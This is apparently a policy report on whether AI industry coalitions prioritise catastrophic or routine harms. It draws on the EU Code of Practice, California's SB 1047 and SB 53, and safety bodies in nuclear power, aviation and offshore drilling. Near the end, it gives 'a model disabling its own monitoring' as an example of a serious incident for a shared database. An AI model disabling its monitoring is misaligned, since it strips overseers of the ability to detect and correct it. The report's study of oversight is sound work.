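|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | On the main list | No separate entry | No separate entry |
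| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list | For possible consideration | Developer decides whether it is systemic |

Assessing the risk of discrimination is largely, though not entirely, optional in the final version. A signatory must follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. But it decides whether any of them is serious enough to need a full assessment, a choice it doesn't have for biological weapons.

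Civil society groups objected to the change. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest at how little the Code did to protect reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was becoming voluntary. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, instead criticised the third draft's requirements on copyright, transparency and external risk assessment. The final Code kept external assessment but allowed exceptions, for instance if a company can't find a suitable assessor.

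Developers also had better access to the experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with these experts. Civil society groups mostly took part in much larger online meetings, where participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them. Both sides could send written comments, but a company could also use its workshops to explain why a test was impractical and answer follow-up questions. A civil society group had less opportunity to do so because its question might lose the vote.

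This access may have helped companies remove discrimination from the compulsory list, but there are other plausible explanations. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Much simpler software can also discriminate, so the drafters had a legal reason to treat discrimination differently from help with designing a pathogen. Some of them also had strong views. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, had already been warning publicly about loss of control.

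The change only partly favoured the companies, since it spared them a compulsory assessment of discrimination but left them with four demanding ones. When the Code was finished, Meta refused to sign it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright. At least for xAI, rules aimed mostly at catastrophes were easier to accept than rules about its training material.

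### What companies research

A coalition draws on what its members already know, so their past research may limit what it can discuss. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

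The team found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a research database, for terms such as "language model". They added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites because the database missed papers that the companies had published only there. An AI model then identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The team divided each paper among its authors' institutions so that no single institution got full credit for joint work. This method gave the equivalent of 1,527 corporate papers and 3,578 academic ones.

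They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-risk areas, including uses such as medicine and finance, and problems such as misinformation and false answers. These areas made up only 4% of the corporate papers on generative AI and 6% of the academic ones, counting all papers and not just those on safety.

| Area | Corporate papers | Share of corporate total | Academic papers | Share of academic total |
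|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as false answers and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, hiring and similar uses | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

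Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as the universities on accuracy, but only about a third as much on misinformation. This is what one would expect if companies care most about the routine harms their customers notice, such as faulty code.

The percentages don't show whether companies prioritise research on catastrophes over research on routine harms, because Strauss and colleagues did not make a similar count of papers on pandemics or loss of control. They found that corporate safety research concentrates on testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). But alignment work can make a chatbot more polite as well as less likely to help a terrorist, so not all of it counts as work on catastrophes.

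The keyword search is also imprecise. Only 18% of the finance papers qualified as safety or reliability research, so most probably mentioned finance for another reason. Companies may also study harms from their products without publishing the results. The paper suggests that commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk explain the gaps, but it tests neither explanation.

Companies mention many routine harms in the documents they publish with their models. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched such documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven American and Chinese model families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, while cyber and CBRN risks gained attention in the last two years. Addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising, received very little attention.

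Academic research showed a similar pattern. About 10 of 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive or mental health. The keyword method is good evidence that some common harms get far less attention than others, although it counts any mention of a harm, whether or not the company acted on it.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that developers and researchers favour risks that are covered by law, easy to identify and likely to yield quick progress. They add that academics tend to follow industry's choice of topics, and acknowledge that these explanations are largely their own judgement. A slur appears in a single reply, so a tester can label it and train a model to avoid it. A student's loss of writing skill takes months to show, and part of the remedy may be to use the product less. A company could therefore take hate speech and bioweapons seriously while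 neglecting harms that grow as satisfied customers use its product more.

### Safety work and binding rules

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use protective technology to weaken regulation. One of the two ways they describe is avoidance, in which a technology helps a company place its activities outside an existing law. For example, a company might train a model on data that never leaves its users' phones, then argue that some privacy rules don't apply because it never collected the data.

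The second is changing what regulators focus on. If companies design and run the tests for dangerous models, officials may come to equate safety with passing those tests. A voluntary standard may then look like a reason not to write a law. The argument applies to routine harms as well as catastrophes, since Yew and Judge discuss privacy and bias alongside alignment and model testing.

Their paper explains how safety work could serve this purpose, but it doesn't measure how often officials have dropped or weakened a rule because of such work. Voluntary work can also lead to binding rules, as the companies' safety frameworks did in California's SB 53. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement in November 2027, according to Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*. The Dumfries House Principles could help him by showing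 that companies accept the idea of red lines, or hinder him if other governments decide the principles are enough.

Other critics complain that the industry resists laws meant to prevent catastrophes. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

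OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did trade associations including TechNet and Chamber of Progress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators adopted some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether they were used in high-risk settings.

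SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also deals with catastrophic risks but requires less than SB 1047. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI didn't fight it the way it had fought SB 1047, but asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association still opposed it.

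Both laws concerned catastrophic risk, so the change in OpenAI's position probably had more to do with what each law required. This fits the prediction that companies will agree more readily on research and disclosure than on limits that could delay a product. But people could oppose SB 1047 without dismissing the danger. Some academics feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, which researchers outside the large companies depend on.

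The Forum published no comment on either bill, consistent with its policy against lobbying. Amazon and Google, both Frontier Model Forum members, were also corporate partners of Chamber of Progress. An official could therefore read the Forum's detailed work on catastrophic risk and then meet an association that was funded by some of the same companies and opposed a law on the same subject. Because a company can raise concern about a catastrophe through one organisation and resist binding rules on it through another, Yew and Judge's argument and the complaint about trade associations can both be true.

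### Whether existential risk distracts people

Critics of AI companies often argue that talk about human extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much different risks worried them.

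The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Respondents in general were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about existential ones. Because the experiments were large and preregistered, they are fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument.

But policy attention is more limited than public concern. A survey respondent can be very worried about both fraud and extinction. A legislator's office has only so many hours for AI policy, so extra interest in catastrophe could take time away from work on fraud even if nobody there became less worried about fraud.

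Alarm about catastrophe could also increase work on other risks. It might persuade a minister to hire ten more AI specialists, some of whom would then work on fraud. An experiment in which officials divided a fixed budget among several risks would come closer to testing whether such alarm distracts from other risks. Records of how agencies assigned their staff before and after a wave of alarming stories would be even better evidence.

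### Different bodies, different priorities

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all companies, is clear evidence against the claim that coalitions favour routine problems. An agency that relied on the forum for advice would learn a lot about biological misuse but almost nothing about bias or addiction. It would also learn less about loss of control than about misuse, though both could be catastrophic.

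The claim is more accurate for technical bodies that measure how chatbots reply to requests. Testers can easily elicit and count hateful or illegal replies, so a benchmark will tend to cover them even if its designers worry more about other risks. Adding a category on weapons helps, but a regulator concerned about AI agents needs a different kind of test.

Partnerships that include civil society have broader agendas, partly because their non-company members raise concerns that developers might not. The NIST consortium's priorities, by contrast, depend largely on which administration is in office.

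Trade associations don't clearly belong to either side. Some opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but they also oppose costly rules on routine matters, as CCIA Europe did with copyright. They seem to care more about what a rule would cost their members than about the type of harm it addresses.

A single answer for the whole industry would be misleading, because even one company can support groups with different priorities. Google funds the Forum's work on catastrophic risks and also belongs to the Partnership on AI, which works on fairness and employment. It opposed SB 1047 and did not sign the Paris call, but it sent representatives to Buckingham Palace to help launch principles that mention existential risk.

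## When have industry bodies reduced the risk of catastrophe?

There is a good case that two American industry bodies have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials together to decide which causes of air crashes to tackle first. Nuclear plants and flights both became much safer after these bodies began work, but regulators and engineers were also working on safety in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO and CAST.

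### Inspection by peers

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 released some radiation and cost billions of dollars. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, partly under the influence of the presidential commission that investigated the accident. By the end of 1980, every utility running or building a nuclear plant in the United States had joined.

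INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, some of them from other utilities, reviews maintenance, training and management and watches the operators handle simulated emergencies, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Reviewers who run similar reactors are hard to fool, and they take useful ideas back to their own plants. James Ellis, then INPO's president, said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that about 13,000 experts had taken part over the years.

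The team gives the plant a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). INPO tells the company's chief executive the grade in private. Chief executives also attend a closed session at which INPO ranks the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The chief executive responsible for a badly run plant therefore has to face others whose own plants might close if that plant has an accident.

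Insurance adds a financial penalty. INPO passes its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, and Ellis lists insurance rates among the reasons members take INPO seriously. If a company ignores INPO, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, but it said that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance.

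Devanney, a critic of the nuclear regulator, gives the Price-Anderson Act much of the credit for INPO's creation. The act requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers, so they in effect insure one another. But in 1979 this contribution was capped at $5 million per reactor per accident, so the fear that another accident would shut down the whole industry was probably a stronger motive.

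### The regulator behind INPO

INPO can embarrass a company, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a reactor to shut down. On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, according to *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The shutdown cost the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

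In January 1988, INPO sent a confidential letter about the Peach Bottom plant to a committee of the company's board (INPO, 1988). It reviewed the history of serious problems at the plant and at headquarters, and recommended changes. The company's president and chairman both left soon afterwards. INPO had been evaluating plants for years by then, so its private pressure had evidently not been enough at Peach Bottom. That pressure had more effect once a government order was costing the company money every day.

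The two bodies also exchange information. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, but if it finds a breach of federal rules and the company doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote. This saves the plants from reporting the same data twice. It also gives an industry body some influence over what the regulator measures, although the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant.

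The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered a similar body for offshore oil, but its co-chairman said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### How much safer did the plants become?

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, credits much of the industry's transformation to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees calls INPO's method communitarian regulation, in which companies hold one another to shared standards. A history can explain how INPO put pressure on its members, but it can't show what would have happened without INPO.

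David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, measured the change more carefully. They recorded how long 47 plants, all in commercial operation by 1976, ran before having to stop. Most unplanned outages begin with a sudden reactor shutdown, which strains equipment and relies on safety systems that may fail. A plant with fewer unplanned outages should therefore have fewer chances of a serious accident.

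Their model gives the risk of an unplanned outage at a plant that has been running for *t* days:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)*

Here *h₀(t)* is a baseline that all the plants share, and *a* is a plant's own level of risk in a given period. The term *bx* adjusts for circumstances such as the time since the plant last refuelled. Without this adjustment, a plant that had just restarted after major repairs, when faults are common, would look riskier than it was.

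On average, the risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). Between the first period and the last, risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 plants and rose significantly at none. The fall was largest at plants that started with a high risk. Some of those may have had bad luck in the late 1970s, but that can't explain an average fall of about half across all the plants.

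The study can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both began pressing every plant to improve at about the same time, so no plants outside INPO were available for comparison. Operators went from 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 to 71 in 1988, and both bodies had pushed for better training. In their abstract, David and colleagues describe the work as "NRC-led". *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) likewise treats Three Mile Island as the start of a sudden, permanent increase in government regulation.

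Other research also suggests that INPO does not deserve all the credit. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, which suggests that government scrutiny helped. Utilities later sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, which lose revenue whenever a reactor is idle. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data used for such research and found a much smaller effect.

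INPO probably reduced the risk, because it gave chief executives detailed knowledge of their plants' weaknesses and strong reasons to fix them. But nobody has measured how much of the improvement it caused.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the pressure, and it was not designed to do so. They found the hole by chance while repairing a cracked nozzle, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated a chance of about 0.6% that the plant's defects would have caused core damage within a year.

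Warning signs had appeared by 1999, when staff had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building nine times after several years without needing to clean them. The reddish-brown deposits were a sign of corrosion, but the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, thought the coolers themselves were corroding. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company later acknowledged that staff had recognised each problem but had not seen what the problems meant together.

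INPO and the NRC both missed the danger. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. The NRC replied that a draft of the audit was unbalanced (NRC, 2004), but its own task force made 51 recommendations. INPO called the event a defining moment for the industry. Notable leaks had occurred at reactors of this type since the early 1980s, yet INPO began its in-depth reviews of the problem only in 2003.

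Davis-Besse also exposes a weakness in the evidence for INPO's success. A reactor can run for months without an unplanned outage while its lid corrodes, so a plant can score well on the measure David and colleagues used while becoming more dangerous in another way. If staff keep the plant running to protect its record, the score may even improve as the danger grows.

In response to the warning, INPO sent recommendations to every plant, and its teams checked what each had done about them. One of INPO's main goals now is to reduce "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to worse ones. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says it aims to halve the number of these events in ten years and has beaten its target every year. Counting precursors would have helped at Davis-Besse only if someone had recognized rust on an air cooler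 as a precursor.

### FLEX after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In the United States, INPO, which does not lobby, worked on a joint response with the industry's research institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which does.

By the end of 2011 the industry had proposed a plan called FLEX. Each plant would keep portable pumps, generators and hoses that could cool the fuel if the normal systems failed, and two national depots would hold more. Companies began buying the equipment before the NRC required it. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power, using installed equipment first, then portable equipment, then help from outside. That August it endorsed, with some clarifications, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide to complying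 with the order.

FLEX fits Kingdon's account of how a finished proposal can be adopted when a disaster suddenly creates demand for one. It was also a response to a catastrophic risk. Portable pumps are useful whether a flood, an earthquake or an unforeseen event cuts the power, and the companies had them in place sooner than they could have rebuilt their plants.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, objected that companies were buying equipment before the NRC had decided what the equipment must withstand, and that it would be harder for the agency to ask for something better once they had spent the money. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a proposed requirement that the equipment withstand the flood and earthquake hazards that plants had recalculated since Fukushima.

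NRC staff had also recommended filters on the emergency vents of about 30 older reactors, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release steam. The industry argued for other methods, and the commissioners never required the filters. American plants are almost certainly better prepared for a long blackout than they were in 2011. But the industry had a large say in deciding how much preparation was enough, and no accident has yet tested those preparations.

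### How CAST chose what to fix

Two American airliners crashed within ten weeks of each other in 1996, killing 340 people. The White House set up a commission, which in February 1997 called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Manufacturers and airlines had already formed their own safety group, and officials joined with the industry in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

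CAST's analysts went through past accidents, listed what had gone wrong and proposed measures that might have prevented each one. They gave every measure three marks out of six:

- **Power** is how likely the measure would have been to prevent the accident if it had worked perfectly.
- **Confidence** is how sure the analysts were that it would work as intended.
- **Applicability** is how often the same problem was likely to come up in future.

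They divided each of the other two scores by six, then multiplied the score for power by both results. A powerful but doubtful measure for an unusual problem might get 6 × 2/6 × 3/6 = 1. A less powerful but more reliable one for a common problem might get 4 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 2.8. A second team then considered cost and practicality before CAST chose its plan.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) ranks types of accident by fatality risk, measured in full planeloads. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1, whatever the size of the plane. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents with a combined risk of 13.9 full planeloads. Twenty collisions on the ground that hurt nobody would add nothing to that total, while one crash into a mountain that killed everyone on board would add 1. Ranking accidents this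 way draws officials' attention to the deadly types, even when other types are more common.

Airlines adopt most of CAST's measures voluntarily. They also pool flight-recorder data and reports from staff, who have some protection from punishment if they admit mistakes. Such reports have led to better training and maintenance procedures, according to the US road safety agency (NHTSA, 2016).

### How much was due to the team?

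The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, which dates the fall to 2007, attributes it to measures from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and helps run CAST, credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities" in *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

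The worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to AeroSafety World. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman 2024) reports that this risk has roughly halved every decade for five decades. American risk fell further between 1998 and 2008, to 17% of its starting level, about a third of the 50% that the worldwide trend would predict.

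CAST could account for much of that gap, but the comparison is rough. The American and worldwide figures measure risk differently, and the American campaign began after some unusually bad years, so the record would probably have improved anyway. Fatal crashes are also so rare that chance strongly affects the figures. At the average rate for 2000–2022, treating each planeload as a separate crash, about one three-year period in six would have no fatal crashes by luck alone.

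Technology explains part of the improvement. Controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working plane into the ground, used to be one of the leading causes of death in aviation. Newer terrain-warning systems compare a plane's position with a digital map and alert the pilots in time to climb. By early 2009, no plane with a working system had had such an accident, according to AeroSafety World (2009). CAST recommended the systems, but engineers had developed them before CAST existed, some airlines were already installing them, and the FAA later made them compulsory. CAST may have sped up their adoption without being the reason for it.

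CAST then aimed to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 cases since October 2021 in which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. As at Davis-Besse, the data existed but nobody had acted on them in time. The government has since moved CAST and similar groups into a new U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which is supposed to combine data better.

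### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development without making sure that key FAA officials knew. It had also persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

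The FAA had long allowed Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacked the staff and expertise to check everything itself. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure while doing this work. Three weeks before the first crash, a new law required the FAA to delegate more. Manufacturers and their trade associations had supported the change as a way to speed up certification.

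CAST did not certify the plane, so the crashes don't prove that its method fails, but they do show its limits. Neither airline was American, so the crashes did not count toward the risk figure that CAST tracks. More importantly, ranking the causes of past accidents is little help with a design flaw that has not yet caused one.

The first Boeing 737 MAX crash gave the FAA a precursor to analyse, and in December 2018 the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, trusting that pilots who had been reminded of the emergency procedure would cope until then. The second crash came three months later. A regulator with the data and the power to act can therefore still rely too heavily on a manufacturer's assumptions.

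### Which conditions hold for AI companies?

INPO and CAST shared several advantages. Frontier AI companies, whose main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, have only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Airlines | Frontier AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common exposure | Strong: one accident could close other plants, and owners share accident costs | Moderate: a crash can frighten other airlines' passengers | Uncertain: no catastrophe has tested it, and companies share no liability |
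| Precursor data | All plants report the same data to INPO | Airlines pool flight data and staff reports | Six companies share some information voluntarily and publish no counts |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, suspension | CAST has none; the FAA can make a measure compulsory | The Forum has announced none |
| Credible regulator | The NRC can shut a reactor | The FAA can ground a plane | The European Commission has legal powers; no American agency has comparable ones |
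| Stable technology | Reactors run for decades | Designs stay in service for decades | New models replace old ones within months |

Precursor data would be the easiest of these for AI companies to copy. They could agree on what counts as a serious incident, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, and report every case to a common database. It took INPO until about three years ago to get all the plants it covers reporting the same data. The Forum also has much less capacity than INPO, which has a staff of about 375 and a budget of about $110 million, more than 35 times the Forum's revenue in 2025.

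Even good incident data would go out of date faster in AI than in nuclear power. A worn pump in one reactor is a useful warning about similar pumps in others, even five years later. A new AI model may fail in ways its predecessor never did, so its developer is more like Boeing introducing a new flight-control program than an airline flying a familiar plane. Incident counts would need to be combined with independent testing of each new model before release.

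Peer inspection would be harder to copy. When INPO began, most utilities were local monopolies, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. An AI company that let a rival's staff study its training methods could lose its lead. The nuclear industry now has a similar problem, because developers of new reactors guard their designs. INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them and has had little contact with others, especially those planning very small reactors. AI companies could use independent inspectors, though these might know less about how the newest models work.

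Under Friedman's proposal, AI companies would share liability roughly as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. The jointly owned insurer that Trout favours would resemble the one nuclear utilities already have.

The most serious gap in the United States is the lack of an AI regulator. INPO's members knew that the NRC could close a plant if private persuasion failed, yet Peach Bottom changed only after a shutdown order. The NRC's role may now shrink. According to the NRC, a 2025 executive order required it to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The fleet is in good condition for now. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that only five of 95 reactors needed extra inspection because of their performance in 2025. If the NRC does step back, precursor counts over the next few years could give the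 first real evidence of how well INPO works with less government pressure.

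## When have industry bodies neglected the risk of catastrophe?

The clearest case is offshore oil drilling in the United States. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, wrote many of the drilling safety standards while lobbying against tougher rules. The records of the chemical, car and banking industries are more mixed. In all four industries, people judged safety by measures that missed important dangers, but an industry body was only sometimes responsible.

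### Fewer injuries at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The federal body that investigates chemical accidents urged BP to commission an independent review. BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. BP had greatly reduced its injury rate and mistakenly took this as evidence that its process safety was acceptable too.

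A refinery's injury count and its risk of catastrophe can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 98 from slips and similar accidents and two from leaks, which can lead to an explosion. If the first number halves while the second triples, total injuries fall to 55.

BP had better warning signs available. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes several. BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three potentially deadly accidents in two weeks in 2000, and British investigators found that managers had been slow to notice deteriorating performance. At Texas City, 23 people had died in the 30 years before the explosion. In 2002 BP considered removing the outdated equipment that later caused the blast, but kept it, partly to save money.

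BP itself was responsible for ignoring these precursors. The Baker panel's task was to review only BP, so it did not examine whether an industry body had encouraged the emphasis on injuries, but it warned that other companies probably had similar weaknesses.

An industry body later helped to correct the problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, told BP to adopt new indicators of safety performance and asked API and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard for them. The union walked out of the drafting committee in 2009, complaining that the industry dominated it. API published the standard in April 2010. It sorts leaks of dangerous material by severity and includes lesser warning signs. This gave refineries a common way to count precursors, but the standard did not cover offshore drilling.

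### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that same month. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. BP had recently reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999.

Three companies made the decisions that led directly to the Deepwater Horizon accident. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. Transocean's crew did not monitor the well closely enough in the final hours before the blowout. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of crew members said some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

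API's part in the disaster began years earlier. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had long been adopting API's recommended practices as federal rules, so gaps in API's standards could become gaps in the law. By 2010 there were no meaningful federal requirements for testing the cement in a well or for the negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well can keep oil and gas out.

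API also resisted a change that might have compensated for such gaps. In 1993 it had published a recommended practice for safety management systems, in which a company identifies the hazards of its operations and plans how to control them. When the regulator tried to make such systems compulsory in the early 2000s, API fought the proposal for years. Britain had adopted a similar requirement after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and many companies drilling in the Gulf already worked under it in the North Sea.

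The US government announced its own requirement in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. It based the requirement on API's 1993 document, although API had helped delay government action. In Kingdon's terms, the solution had been ready for 17 years before a disaster opened the policy window.

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, API also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped officials identify dangers. Companies lost control of wells in the Gulf 79 times between 1996 and 2009. Each time, oil or gas flowed where it should not have, which makes these incidents precursors to a major blowout.

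API rejected the commission's criticism. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), API's Erik Milito complained that the commission was casting doubt on a whole industry because of one incident. This is a fair objection to treating every driller as if it were BP, but the case against API rests mainly on its own conduct in the decade before the explosion.

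The commission also pointed out that offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones between 2004 and 2009, though many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that rules and working culture matter, but it isn't direct evidence about blowouts, because workers also die in falls and other ordinary accidents. Compulsory safety systems might not have saved the Deepwater Horizon, since Transocean already had a safety manual, which some of its crews found hard to use.

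### A safety institute inside the lobby

The commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, and adapted to drilling. The institute's own staff and experts on loan from companies would audit every member, and members might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of drilling in federal waters. Above all, the commission wanted the institute to be separate from API, because it thought an organisation that lobbied against safety rules could not credibly police safety.

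Oil executives had some good reasons not to copy INPO exactly. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while drilling rigs move between very different wells. Oil companies also compete directly, so an inspector on loan from a rival might learn commercial secrets. But these reasons only affect how to run inspections, and none of them requires a lobbying organisation to be in charge.

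API was already developing its own deepwater safety programme when the commission reported, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. In 2011 it set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The campaign group Oil Change International responded to the plan in *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role*, objecting that the industry was pressing ahead despite the commission's comments on API's conflict of interest.

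The center collects incident data from its members, shares lessons and accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management systems. Federal rules now require such audits, and the regulator has approved the center as an accrediting body. This improves on voluntary systems that nobody checked, but the companies under audit still have a large say in who may audit them. In 2016, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, was still urging the industry to create an independent safety body.

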